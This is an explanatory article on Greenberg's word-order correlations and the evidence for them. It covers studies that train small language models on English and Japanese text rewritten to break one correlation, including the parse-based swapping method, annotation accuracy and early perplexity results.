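# Can language models learn word orders that human languages avoid? Tests that rewrite sentences to break Greenberg's correlations

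## What are Greenberg's word-order correlations?

Word-order correlations are statistical tendencies in how the world's languages order words. A language that puts the verb before its object, as English does in "eat sushi", usually also puts words like "in" and "from" before the noun and auxiliaries before the main verb, and many other pairs follow the same pattern. A language that puts the verb after the object, as Japanese does, usually reverses all these orders. The American linguist Joseph Greenberg described the pattern in 1963, and linguists often call these tendencies Greenbergian correlations. Some languages are exceptions, and linguists still disagree about why the correlations exist.

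One old proposal is that languages that follow the correlations are easier to learn. To test this, researchers can train a language model (a program that learns to predict text) on an altered language, which they could not do with a child. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on altered versions of English and Japanese, each of which broke one correlation. The models tended to learn the altered versions more slowly, though they caught up on some measures.

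### Heads and dependents

Each correlation concerns a pair of elements. The head is the element that patterns with the verb, and the dependent is the element that patterns with the object. In "from Tokyo", the head is "from" and the dependent is the noun phrase "Tokyo". Words like "from" are adpositions, which are called prepositions if they come before the noun phrase and postpositions if they come after it. English and Japanese have nearly opposite orders for the pairs that matter most here.

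| Head and dependent | English | Japanese | Japanese, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb, object | eat sushi | sushi o taberu | sushi eat |
| adposition, noun phrase | from Tokyo | Tōkyō kara | Tokyo from |
| auxiliary, verb | is eating | tabete iru | eating is |
| copula, predicate | is a teacher | sensei da | teacher is |
| noun, genitive | a friend of Hanako | Hanako no tomodachi | Hanako's friend |

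English is mostly head-initial and Japanese is head-final. A language is harmonic if its pairs agree in direction and non-harmonic if they disagree. Few languages are harmonic throughout. English, for example, allows "Hanako's friend" as well as "a friend of Hanako", and it puts the subject before the verb even though subjects pattern with objects.

### From 30 languages to 625

Greenberg drew up 45 universals from a sample of 30 languages, most of them about order. Many have the form "if a language has X, it has Y". A typical one is the fourth, which states that languages whose normal order is subject, object, verb (SOV) have postpositions far more often than chance would explain. In another, prepositions go with genitives that follow the noun, and postpositions with genitives that precede it.

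Greenberg's sample had only thirty languages, and some of them resembled each other because they were related or spoken near each other. He was also looking for rules with few or no exceptions, rather than trying to find out which pairs of elements have an order that correlates with the order of verb and object. Linguists who built on his work in the 1970s often assumed a list of such pairs without checking it. Dryer (1992) checked it against a database of 625 languages in *The Greenbergian Word Order Correlations*.

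Any such count is difficult because languages are not independent. Spanish and Italian both have prepositions because Latin had them, so they are one piece of evidence, not two. Dryer therefore counted genera, which are groups of related languages no more than about 4,000 years old, such as Germanic or Romance. Unrelated neighbouring languages also borrow word order from each other, sometimes across a whole continent, so Dryer sorted the genera into six large areas and checked whether the same preference appeared in all of them. If there were no real preference, six independent areas would all favour a given type only once in 64 times.

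Adpositions passed the test easily. Languages with object-verb order (OV) had postpositions in 107 genera and prepositions in 7. Languages with verb-object order (VO) had prepositions in 70 genera and postpositions in 12. In all six areas, postpositions were more common among OV languages and prepositions among VO languages, although the margin for VO languages in South America was only one genus.

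Dryer defines a correlation pair as a head and a dependent such that the head comes first significantly more often in VO languages than in OV languages. The definition is comparative, so a pair can qualify even if the same order is more common in both groups. For example, nouns usually come before their relative clauses in both. Japanese, an OV language, puts the relative clause first (roughly, "I-bought book"), as do 26 OV genera in all, but 37 put the noun first. Among VO languages, only one genus, Chinese, puts the relative clause first, while 60 put the noun first.

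By this standard Dryer kept sixteen pairs besides verb and object. Seven involve a verb: auxiliary and verb, negative auxiliary and verb, copula and predicate, "want" and the verb it governs, verb and adpositional phrase ("slept on the floor"), verb and manner adverb ("ran slowly"), and verb and subject. Six pair a phrase or clause with a grammatical word: an adposition, an article, a separate plural word, a question particle, "that" or "because". The other three are noun and genitive, noun and relative clause, and adjective and standard of comparison ("taller than Bob").

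Some of the correlations are better supported than others. Noun and genitive did not meet the six-area criterion, because the difference was slightly reversed in Australia and New Guinea. Dryer kept the pair because the difference was large elsewhere. Averaged over the areas, the genitive came first in 89% of OV genera and 45% of VO genera. Copula and predicate failed in the same area, where the VO evidence came from only one Australian language, Wembawemba. Xu and colleagues later altered five pairs, including these two. Because these two correlations are less well supported, it would be less surprising if changing one of them had little effect on a model than if changing adpositions did.

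Dryer found no correlation between the order of adjective and noun and the order of verb and object, although linguists had widely believed that adjectives follow the noun in VO languages and precede it in OV languages. Adjectives more often follow the noun in both types, by 74 genera to 55 among OV languages and by 55 to 40 among VO languages. Adjective-first order was, if anything, slightly more common among VO languages. English "tall man" therefore breaks no correlation, even though the adjective is a dependent that precedes its head in a head-initial language.

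Dryer took failures like this one as evidence against the idea that the correlations come from lining up heads with heads. Dryer proposed instead that the verb-like element is a single word and the object-like element is a phrase that can grow, which would explain why relative clauses pattern with objects and lone adjectives do not. The experiments require only that the correlated pairs exist, whatever the cause. Xu and colleagues use "head" and "dependent" simply as names for the verb-like and object-like members of each pair.

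### Rare, not impossible

The most accessible count is in Dryer's chapter *Relationship between the Order of Object and Verb...* in the World Atlas of Language Structures, an online database. The chapter sorts 1,142 languages by their order of object and verb and by the type of adposition they use. Of these, 158 don't fit the classification, mostly because they have no dominant order for one of the two pairs (object and verb, or adposition and noun). The rest divide as follows.

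| | Postpositions | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|
| Object before verb (OV) | 472 | 14 |
| Verb before object (VO) | 42 | 456 |

About 97% of the OV languages in the table have postpositions, and about 92% of the VO languages have prepositions. The two mixed combinations together account for 56 of the 984 languages, or roughly 6%.

Persian is one of the 14. It puts the verb after the object but has prepositions, so "he gave the money to us" is, word for word, "money to us gave". Koyra Chiini, a language of Mali, has the opposite mixture. It puts the verb before the object but has postpositions, so "I arrive in the house" is "I arrive house the in". Children learn these languages without any known difficulty, and tens of millions of people grew up speaking Persian. Such combinations are implausible, in the sense that a language picked at random is unlikely to have them, but they are not impossible.

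An impossible language is one with a rule that no human language is thought to allow. Linguists' usual examples involve counting, such as a negative that always goes after the third word or a marker on every third word. The best-known objection to using language models as evidence in linguistics, made by Noam Chomsky and others, concerns impossible languages. English with postpositions would be odd, but nothing known about human languages rules it out.

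Dryer's atlas chapter points out that the rare languages are often atypical in other ways. Of 35 VO languages with postpositions for which Dryer had data on the genitive, 31 put the genitive before the noun, as OV languages usually do, and only one put it after. A language that is head-initial in everything except its adpositions must therefore be much rarer than the figure of 42 suggests. The mixed order of some languages can also be traced to a historical change. Tigre, a Semitic language of Eritrea, descends from VO languages and switched to OV under the influence of neighbouring Cushitic languages, but kept its prepositions.

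Each correlation is a real tendency with many exceptions, and languages that are consistent on every pair of orders are not the norm. Dryer (1992) compared five orders at once and found fully consistent OV languages in 21 genera and OV languages with at least one mismatch in 30. For VO languages, the figures were 18 and 40. Most of the mismatches arose because languages in general tend to put relative clauses after the noun and subjects before the verb. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) used a different set of five orders and found that documented languages cluster towards the two ends of the scale, head-final and head-initial.

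### Do the correlations survive shared ancestry?

In *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals* (*Nature*, 2011), Dunn, Greenhill and colleagues argued that most of this pattern came from the histories of individual language families. They used a method from evolutionary biology to study eight word-order features in four families (Austronesian, Indo-European, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan). They built family trees from basic vocabulary and then, according to a summary on the Austronesian Basic Vocabulary Database website, fitted two models of change to each pair of features in each family. In the independent model, for example, a language switches from prepositions to postpositions at the same rate whatever the order of its verb and object. In the dependent model, the rate may differ between VO and OV languages. If the dependent model fits better, the two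 features have evolved together.

Dunn and colleagues found few strong links between word-order features, and the links differed from family to family. For instance, numeral and adjective order were linked in Austronesian but not in the other three families. The researchers concluded that most dependencies are specific to particular lineages and that cultural evolution shapes word order more than any universal preference does.

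Several linguists objected. Dryer (2011), in *The evidence for word order correlations*, made probably the most damaging point, that the method needs variation within a family to detect anything. All the Bantu languages in the sample have VO order and prepositions, so the method counted Bantu as a family without a correlation. Dryer asked the reader to imagine a world in which every family was uniform, some entirely OV with postpositions and the others entirely VO with prepositions. The correlation would be perfect, but the method would not detect it in any family.

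Dryer then counted the uniform families in the real world. There were 117, many of them small or represented by one language. Of these, 114 had one of the two harmonic combinations, and the three exceptions all lay within 500 kilometres of each other in northern Peru. In each of the 16 mixed families, at least half the languages were harmonic. Dryer conceded to Dunn and colleagues that factors other than cognition probably play the larger part in determining a language's word order. Levinson and colleagues, replying for the *Nature* team, accepted that the methods could be improved but denied that they had fatal flaws.

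Later work has mostly supported Dryer on the main question. In 2018 the linguist Gerhard Jäger fitted similar models to 34 families, including models that covered all of them at once, and found a group of word-order features that correlate universally. Hartung, Jäger and colleagues (2022) took up this result in *Typological Word Order Correlations with Logistic Brownian Motion*. The largest recent test, *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025), examined 191 proposed universals using Grambank, a database that describes the grammar of 2,430 languages. Two of its authors, Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray, also worked on the *Nature* paper.

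Of the 191 universals, 174 had support before the statistical model controlled for ancestry and geography, and 89 had support afterward. Only 60 also had support in a further analysis, which, like the 2011 study, tested whether features change together along the branches of a family tree. Of the 65 universals that link one word order to another, 36 had support after the controls, and 24 of those also had support in the further analysis. Greenberg's fourth universal, that SOV languages tend to have postpositions, was among those with strong support, and adposition order appeared in more of the surviving links than any other feature. Languages also moved into the predicted combinations faster than out of them.

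Many of the 65 universals concern order inside the noun phrase, such as the placement of numerals and adjectives, and don't involve the verb, so "24 of 65" is not the share of Dryer's pairs that survive. The study shows that raw counts can mislead, since about half of the universals that looked sound without controls failed once controls were added. The adposition correlation still held with the controls. Verkerk and colleagues say that comparisons of this kind cannot identify the cause, but they suggest that computer simulation and experiments on learning might.

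### What a model learns, and how to measure it

A learner's preference for some languages over others is an example of inductive bias. Any learner sees a limited number of examples, and many rules will fit them. Someone who hears 2, 4, 8 may expect 16, by doubling, or 14, by adding two, then four, then six. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner favor one rule over others that fit equally well. It can be anything from a built-in rule to a side effect of how the learner stores what it has seen. A learner with a mild bias against a pattern can still acquire it, but will need more examples.

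Xu and colleagues trained causal and masked language models. A causal model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as LTG-BERT, predicts hidden tokens from the context on both sides. This difference could matter for word order, because only the causal model has to predict each token without access to the rest of the phrase.

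Both sorts of model produce probabilities, and the basic measure of a bad guess is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. For a causal model,

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token at 1/8 costs three. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its tokens. Perplexity turns the average back into a more intuitive number:

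perplexity = 2^(total surprisal ÷ number of tokens).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which total 8 and average 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that raised the second probability to 1/2 would reduce the average to 1.75 bits and the perplexity to about 3.4. A masked model doesn't predict tokens in a chain from left to right, so researchers hide tokens and average the surprisal at the gaps. The result is not comparable with a causal model's perplexity.

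Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have nothing to do with a given feature such as adpositions, so a model could get adpositions badly wrong and still have a respectable score. Minimal pairs test the feature more directly. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which follows the grammar under test, such as "she lives in Paris" and "she lives Paris in". The researcher computes the surprisal of each sentence and counts the model as correct if the grammatical one has lower surprisal. That is the first sentence for a model trained on ordinary English and the second for a model trained on English with postpositions. Guessing would score 50%.

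### The logic of the test

Researchers copy a large body of real text and reverse one correlation pair in the copy. They train a new model on each version, with the same design and the same amount of training, and test each model on unseen text with the word order it was trained on. If the model trained on the altered copy learns more slowly or ends up worse, and nothing else differs, then that type of model has a bias toward the correlation.

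The comparison is fair if the rewriting is reversible, meaning that each original sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence. Both versions then contain the same information, and an ideal predictor would have the same total surprisal on either, so a gap between the two models comes from the models and not from the language. Learning speed deserves as much attention as the final score. Children learn Persian, so a model should not be expected to fail on Persian-like English, and a mild bias would more naturally show up as slower learning.

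It is hard to break a correlation without changing anything else that could affect learning. Moving English adpositions behind their nouns breaks a correlation, but it also replaces prepositions with postpositions, and the model may simply be biased toward prepositions. Testing Japanese as well helps separate these explanations. A bias toward prepositions would make altered English harder to learn and altered Japanese, which gains prepositions, easier, whereas a bias toward harmony would make both harder. A program that rewrites millions of sentences will also get some of them wrong, and a model may do worse on garbled text whatever its word order.

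## How is a corpus rewritten to break one correlation?

To reverse the adpositions in 100 million words of Wikipedia, a program has to find every adposition and work out where its noun phrase begins and ends. Xu and colleagues took this information from an automatic grammatical analysis of each sentence, then applied rules that swap one phrase with another. They made five altered copies of an English text, one for each of five correlation pairs, and did the same with a Japanese text.

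### The dependency parse

A dependency parse arranges the words of a sentence in a tree. Every word except the root has exactly one parent, with a label for the grammatical relation between them. In "she ate sushi", the root is "ate", and its children are "she" (labelled nsubj, for subject) and "sushi" (obj, for object). A word and everything below it in the tree usually form a phrase, so the tree shows which words have to move together.

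Xu and colleagues parsed sentences with Stanza, an open-source parser. Its labels follow Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that uses one set of relations for many languages. The scheme makes content words the parents of grammatical words. In "from July", for example, "July" is the parent of "from", although "from" is the head of the correlation pair. The parent in the tree is therefore sometimes the head of the pair and sometimes the dependent.

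| Head and dependent | Labels | Parent in the tree | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb, object | obj, iobj, obl, ccomp, xcomp, advcl, expl, cop | verb | advcl only if the clause has no subject |
| adposition, noun phrase | case | noun | parent is a noun, name, number or pronoun |
| copula, predicate | cop | copula, after a correction | none in English |
| auxiliary, verb | aux | verb | none |
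| noun, genitive | nmod | noun | in English, the genitive has "of" |

The paper's running example is "The fact is that the season of strawberries is running from July to August". The table below shows its parse after the correction that makes the copula (the first "is") the parent of its predicate.

| Word | Parent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The | fact | det |
| fact | is (first) | nsubj |
| is (first) | none | root |
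| that | running | mark |
| the | season | det |
| season | running | nsubj |
| of | strawberries | case |
| strawberries | season | nmod |
| is (second) | running | aux |
| running | is (first) | cop |
| from | July | case |
| July | running | obl |
| to | August | case |
| August | running | obl |

### The swapping algorithm

The program works down the tree from the root. It keeps a stack, a list from which it always takes the item added last.

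1. Put the root on the stack.
2. Take the last word off the stack. If the program has already visited that word, take the next one.
3. Look at each child of the word. If the word and the child are the head and dependent of the chosen pair, exchange their positions.
4. Put every child that the program has not yet visited on the stack.
5. Go back to step 2 until the stack is empty.

This is a depth-first search, which follows one branch of the tree to its end before starting the next. It reaches pairs nested inside other pairs, such as a verb and object within a clause that is the object of another verb. Xu and colleagues adapted this procedure to each pair and language. For adpositions and auxiliaries, for instance, the head is the child, so step 3 has to test the relation in the opposite direction.

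Step 3 exchanges spans, which are unbroken runs of words. If the program exchanged only the words "running" and "July", "running from July to August" would become "July from running to August", which separates "from" from "July". A dependent's span is normally the word and everything below it in the tree, so "from" moves with "July". The head's span has to be smaller, because a verb's objects are also below it in the tree. In this example, the span of "running" is "is running".

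The adposition swap is the simplest to follow. The example has three case labels, on "of", "from" and "to", and in each phrase the program exchanges the adposition with its noun phrase:

> The fact is that the season strawberries of is running July from August to.

Nothing else moves. The result is a VO language with postpositions, the rare combination found in Koyra Chiini.

The verb–object swap takes more steps. The program starts at the root, the first "is". Its child "running" has the label cop, which the rules count as a verb–object relation, so the program exchanges "is" with the whole clause that begins with "that":

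> The fact that the season of strawberries is running from July to August is.

Later it reaches "running", which has two dependents after it, "from July" and "to August". The program mirrors them around the verb:

> The fact that the season of strawberries to August from July is running is.

Xu and colleagues apply both of these steps to the corpus, but they leave the first out of their printed example to keep it readable. The prepositions still come before their nouns, so the result is an OV language with prepositions, like Persian.

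In general, the program turns H D1 D2 into D2 D1 H, where H is the head and D1 and D2 are its dependents. Mirroring keeps each dependent about as far from the head as before. If the program moved the two phrases as a block, the order would be D1 D2 H, and "from July" would no longer be next to its verb. The altered language would then differ from English in the distance between heads and dependents as well as in their order, and either difference could affect learning.

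The copula–predicate version of the sentence is the one in which only the first "is" has moved. The auxiliary–verb version sends the second "is" to the end: "the season of strawberries running from July to August is". In the noun–genitive version, "the season of strawberries" becomes "the of strawberries season", and the rest of the sentence stays as it was. (An early version of the paper prints this example with the auxiliary at the end too, apparently by mistake.)

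### Difficult cases in English

The five pairs do not correspond neatly to labels in a parse, and the hardest to pin down is verb and object. Linguists have no agreed test for what counts as an object in the broad sense that matters here. Xu and colleagues drew up five definitions, from "very tight" to "very loose", and chose the second loosest. It includes:

- direct and indirect objects
- prepositional objects ("relied on her")
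- complement clauses ("said that it rained") and complement verb phrases ("wants to leave")
- prepositional phrases of time and place ("slept on the floor")
- non-finite adverbial clauses ("left early to catch the train").

The program leaves finite adverbial clauses, such as "because she was tired", in place. The parser gives finite and non-finite adverbial clauses the same label, so the program treats a clause as finite if its verb has its own subject. This usually works, but it misclassifies phrases like "weather permitting", which has a subject but isn't finite.

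As a result, the verb–object version reverses several of Dryer's pairs at once: verb and object, verb and adpositional phrase, "want" and the verb it governs, and copula and predicate. It changes English much more than the other four versions do and produces more complicated rearrangements.

Copulas cause a different problem. In "Bill is honest", an example from Universal Dependencies' *cop* guideline, "honest" is the parent of both "Bill" and "is". Universal Dependencies uses this analysis because many languages often omit the copula. The Russian for "Ivan is the best dancer" is, word for word, "Ivan best dancer", and the analysis gives the Russian and English sentences the same basic structure. But the swapping rules require the copula to be the parent of its predicate, as it is in most syntacticians' analyses of English. Xu and colleagues therefore start by reversing the link, and they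 attach the modifiers of the verb phrase to the copula.

It is hard to decide by rule which modifiers should move to the copula. Inria's *Head change for copula*, a page by developers of a related annotation scheme, gives French examples. In "le dessert était bon d'après ma femme" ("the dessert was good according to my wife"), "according to my wife" should attach to the copula. But in a clause meaning "for which the price of the plane ticket will be higher", "for which" should stay with the adjective. Whichever default the developers chose got one of these examples wrong.

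The same difficulty occurs in the altered English. The program changed "he was active in the rsp student wing" to "he active was in the rsp student wing". The human annotator wanted "he active in the rsp student wing was", because "in the rsp student wing" modifies "active".

For genitives, the label nmod covers both "John's book" and "book of John", but the program swaps only phrases with "of", because "John's book" already has the dependent first. The head's span includes numerals and compound nouns before the noun but not the article, so "the" stays at the front in "the of strawberries season". Xu and colleagues settled on these boundaries by trial and error over several rounds of checking.

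Coordination, the joining of words or phrases with "and" or "or", needed rules of its own. If one head has two dependents joined by "and", they move together, so "we are students and teachers" becomes "we students and teachers are". If each head has its own dependent, each pair swaps separately, and "we like cats and love dogs" becomes "we cats like and dogs love". The trouble comes when there are two heads and one dependent:

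| Original | Program's output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| we sing and dance in the park | we in the park sing and dance | yes |
| we dance and play tag | we tag dance and play | no |

The singing and the dancing both happen in the park, but "tag" is the object of "play" only, so the second output should have been "we dance and tag play". The parser gives the two sentences the same tree, so no rule that uses only the tree can treat them differently. Xu and colleagues chose to move the dependent in front of both verbs every time, knowing this would produce some errors.

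Moving words can also make punctuation and capitalization wrong. Wang and Eisner (2017), in *The Galactic Dependencies Treebanks*, give the example "Jane loves her dog, Lexie." With the object first, the sentence needs an extra comma and an extra capital letter: "Her dog, Lexie, Jane loves." To avoid this problem, Xu and colleagues removed all punctuation and put the English text in lower case. They cleaned the baseline corpus the same way so that it would differ from the altered copies only in word order.

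### Difficult cases in Japanese

The running example has a Japanese counterpart. These are some of its phrases before and after the swaps.

| Pair | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| adposition, noun phrase | shichigatsu kara (July from) | kara shichigatsu |
| noun, genitive | ichigo no kisetsu (strawberry of season) | kisetsu ichigo no |
| copula, predicate | jijitsu dearu (fact is) | dearu jijitsu |
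| auxiliary, verb | tsudui teiru (running is) | teiru tsudui |

The verb–object version mirrors the order of dependents, as in English. In a word-for-word English gloss of the Japanese, "July from August to running is" becomes "running is August to July from".

Japanese marks a noun's role with a particle after it, such as *ga* for subjects and *o* for objects. "I threw the ball" is *watashi ga bōru o nageta*. A speaker can make the ball the topic by moving it to the front and marking it with *wa*, as in *bōru wa watashi ga nageta*. Because *wa* replaces *o*, the particle no longer shows the noun's role, and the parser often mislabels it. Xu and colleagues therefore leave every phrase marked with *wa* and every subject marked with *ga* in place. The program treats the verb's remaining noun phrases as objects in the loose sense, even if the parser labels one a subject. Leaving topics in place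 also makes linguistic sense, because Greenberg's correlations concern a language's ordinary order and a fronted topic departs from it.

The English program swaps the auxiliary with the whole verb phrase, but the Japanese program swaps it only with the verb. Linguists usually analyse Japanese auxiliaries as suffixes, so moving *teiru* to the start of a long verb phrase would in effect split a word. The two auxiliary experiments are therefore less alike than they appear. The auxiliary stays next to its verb in the altered Japanese, but four words separate them in the altered English phrase "running from July to August is".

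Some Japanese words act as a different part of speech from the one the parser assigns them. The particle *no* can turn a verb or an adjective into a noun, as when *hataraku* ("work") becomes *hataraku no* ("working"), but the parser still tags *hataraku* as a verb. A rule that covered only words tagged as nouns would miss the adposition that follows, so the program counts such words as nouns. Conversely, nouns like *ketsujō* ("absence") act as verbs when *suru* ("do") follows. Writers sometimes drop *suru*, and the program then treats the noun as a verb if it has an object or a similar dependent.

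The Japanese annotation gives the copula label only to *desu*. Xu and colleagues extended it to other forms, including *dearu* ("is"), *janai* ("is not") and the verb *naru* ("become"), as long as the sentence has a subject. Japanese is written without spaces, so they also had to choose what counts as a word. They used a version of the parser with longer units, which suit analyzing sentence structure better than the default short ones.

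### How accurate is the rewriting?

To measure the errors that remained, Xu and colleagues checked 280 sentences of training text in each language, 120 for verb and object and 40 for each of the other pairs. For every sentence, a native speaker listed the swaps that the program should have made. The program's own swaps then gave two scores:

precision = correct swaps ÷ swaps the program made

recall = correct swaps ÷ swaps it should have made.

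The annotators also rated each altered sentence from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the sentence was perfect, a 4 meant it had a minor error or an unlikely but valid change, and a 1 meant all or most of the swaps had serious errors.

| Pair | English precision | English recall | English rating | Japanese precision | Japanese recall | Japanese rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copula, predicate | 59.1% | 54.2% | 4.4 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 4.8 |
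| auxiliary, verb | 95.8% | 95.8% | 5.0 | 72.7% | 83.3% | 4.5 |
| noun, genitive | 80.0% | 80.0% | 4.8 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 4.8 |
| verb, object | 74.4% | 73.4% | 4.3 | 85.9% | 81.6% | 4.2 |
| adposition, noun phrase | 78.9% | 81.8% | 4.7 | 85.8% | 89.0% | 4.6 |

The program's scores are nearly perfect for English auxiliaries, mostly between 70% and 90% for the other categories, and much lower for copulas. In English, about four in ten of its copula swaps were wrong, and almost half of the swaps it should have made were missed or made incorrectly. The altered copula sentences still averaged 4.4 out of 5.

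Precision and recall differ from the ratings because they give no credit for a near miss. "He active was in the rsp student wing" counts as one wrong swap and one missing swap, although most of the sentence is correct. If the program had left the sentence alone, only recall would have fallen. The verb–object versions have the worst ratings in both languages, even though their precision and recall are far better than those of the copula versions. Copulas are also the rarest of the five targets and adpositions the most common, so a 20% error rate on adpositions may put more wrong swaps into the corpus than a 40% error rate on copulas.

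The check used only 40 sentences for a pair such as copula and predicate. The program had made no swaps in half of them, so the annotators could look for swaps it had missed. The English copula scores are consistent with 13 correct swaps out of 22 made and 24 needed, so a few different sentences could have changed the scores noticeably. One English speaker and two Japanese speakers, all co-authors of the paper, did the annotation, and only one person judged each sentence. They also rated altered sentences from two grammar tests that the researchers later gave the models. These ratings averaged between 4.3 and 5.0, so the program handled the test sentences about as well as the training text.

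### Earlier rewritten corpora

Researchers had rewritten corpora before, but not to break a single correlation, and they usually did not measure how often the rewriting went wrong. Wang and Eisner wanted more training data for parsers, since most languages have few or no sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. They took hand-parsed texts in 37 languages and rearranged the dependents of nouns, verbs or both to imitate the word order of other languages. With noun phrases modelled on French and clauses modelled on Hindi, an English sentence became "Every move Google makes this future particular closer brings". The combinations produced 53,428 languages, including the originals.

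Wang and Eisner pointed out that some of these languages would break typological tendencies, for example by putting verbs first in their phrases and nouns last in theirs. But a typical language in the collection differs from its source in many ways at once. The program also draws each order at random, using probabilities from a statistical model. Texts usually became harder to parse as a result, and slightly harder even when the program redrew the order of a language from that language's own statistics. Writers choose among the available orders for a reason, and a random draw loses that information. The rules that Xu and colleagues wrote do not add this randomness, because they always give the same output for the same parse.

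Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, studied learning by rewriting English into six languages, one for each possible order of subject, verb and object. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that experts had parsed by hand. This avoided parser errors but limited the training set to about 35,000 sentences. They deleted a verb from each sentence and trained a recurrent neural network, an older design than the models in the later study, to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

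The network correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural 95.4% of the time with subject–verb–object order (SVO), but only 90.6% of the time with subject–object–verb order (SOV). In SOV sentences the object stands between the subject and the verb, which can cause errors if its number differs from the subject's. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues removed every sentence with a direct object from the SOV training data. The remaining sentences fit two rules: the subject is the first of the verb's main noun phrases, or it is the one closest before the verb. They then tested the network on sentences with objects. It was right 92.8% of the time when subject and object had the same number, but only 60.3% when they differed. The network had evidently learned to pick the closest noun, an inductive bias toward recent words.

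This bias did not match how common the word orders are among the world's languages. The network did best on subjects with object–verb–subject order (95.7%), which only about 1% of languages use, and it did worse on SOV than on SVO, although SOV is more common. But Ravfogel and colleagues moved only subjects, objects and verbs. Their SOV English kept its prepositions, which made it non-harmonic, and they had no harmonic SOV English to compare it with. They left consistent reordering across different kinds of phrase for future work.

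Two other studies built such languages differently. In *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication* (2020), Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell asked, across 51 languages, whether real grammars serve communication better than invented ones. For every label in the parse, their invented grammars set whether the child goes to the left or right of its parent and how close. Xu and colleagues took most of their matches between labels and correlation pairs from this work. In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021), White and Cotterell generated artificial languages from scratch, which gives full control over the grammar but loses the variety of real text.

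### Why one pair, and why two languages?

Reversing all five pairs in English would produce a largely head-final language, much like Japanese, that follows the correlations. Breaking them requires changing only some of the pairs. Changing one pair at a time also keeps the altered language close to the original, so any difference in learning has fewer possible causes. The verb–object version is an exception, because its loose definition of "object" covers so much that it changes more of the language.

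Applying the same change to English and Japanese fills in all four combinations of two orders. For adpositions, they are as follows.

| | Prepositions | Postpositions |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | original English | altered English |
| Object before verb | altered Japanese | original Japanese |

A bias toward prepositions would favour the left-hand column, whereas a bias toward harmony would favour the two original corpora, which are in opposite corners. Each altered corpus has a baseline in its own language, so Xu and colleagues never need to compare English directly with Japanese, a comparison that would be hard to interpret.

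The design cannot separate harmony from errors in the rewriting, because only the non-harmonic corpora contain such errors.

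## Do models learn the rewritten languages less well?

In most comparisons, models learn the rewritten languages slightly less well. Xu and colleagues measured learning in three ways. On the most direct measure, models trained on the original word order did better than models trained on rewritten text in all ten comparisons. On each of the other two measures, they did better in six of ten. The statistical tests make these results look firmer than they are, and it is unclear whether models take longer to learn the rewritten languages or never learn them quite as well.

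### How the models were trained

Xu and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 small (causal) and LTG-BERT (masked), from random weights, so neither had already seen ordinary English or Japanese. They chose LTG-BERT because the winner of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on limited data, had built on it.

Xu and colleagues took their text from Wikipedia, using 100 million words per language for training, 10 million for validation and 1 million for testing. Speech to children would have been closer to what human learners hear, but they expected the parser to make fewer mistakes on Wikipedia, which resembled its training data. Each model went through its training text 12 times. A score for each pass, or epoch, gives a learning curve with 12 points.

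Training the same model twice on the same text gives slightly different results, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Xu and colleagues used three seeds for each combination of model and corpus. Each language had seven corpora: the five altered copies, the baseline copy (cleaned but not reordered) and the original with its punctuation intact. With two languages and two kinds of model, this made 84 training runs.

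The original corpus is included to check the effect of cleaning. Models trained on it had only slightly better perplexity than the baseline models, so removing punctuation didn't change the task much. All comparisons below are between altered and baseline models. Each of the ten conditions is one altered pair in one language, such as English with its adpositions reversed.

| Measure | What it covers | Conditions in which the baseline was significantly better | After correction for 30 tests |
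|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | all tokens in unseen text | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Minimal pairs for the changed order | the altered rule itself | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| BLiMP and JBLiMP | other parts of the grammar | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The last column uses a Bonferroni correction. A test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference, so 30 tests would produce one or two false alarms. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0017.

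### Perplexity

For each epoch, Xu and colleagues subtracted the baseline model's perplexity from the altered model's:

ΔPPL = PPL(altered) − PPL(baseline).

A positive value means that the altered model predicted its own language less well.

The researchers calculated perplexity per token in English but per character in Japanese. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so moving a word creates new strings of characters, and the software that cuts text into tokens may cut them differently. Suppose a model's total surprisal on a passage is 1,000 bits. If the passage has 250 tokens, the average is 4 bits per token and the perplexity is 16. If reordering the passage reduces it to 240 tokens, the perplexity rises to about 18, even if the total surprisal stays the same. Moving words doesn't change the number of characters, so dividing by characters is safer.

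With GPT-2, ΔPPL settled above zero in both languages. With LTG-BERT, it ended slightly above zero in English and scattered around zero in Japanese. The verb–object versions tended to have the worst perplexity. They also contain many syntactically complex swaps, and annotators rated them lowest, so some of that gap may come from rewriting errors. Xu and colleagues describe the overall differences as not very large.

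Surprisingly, models had lower perplexity on the altered Japanese corpora than on ordinary Japanese early in training, though this quickly reversed for GPT-2. Xu and colleagues suggest that altered Japanese has shallow patterns that a model learns easily, even though the language as a whole is harder to learn. They didn't identify the patterns.

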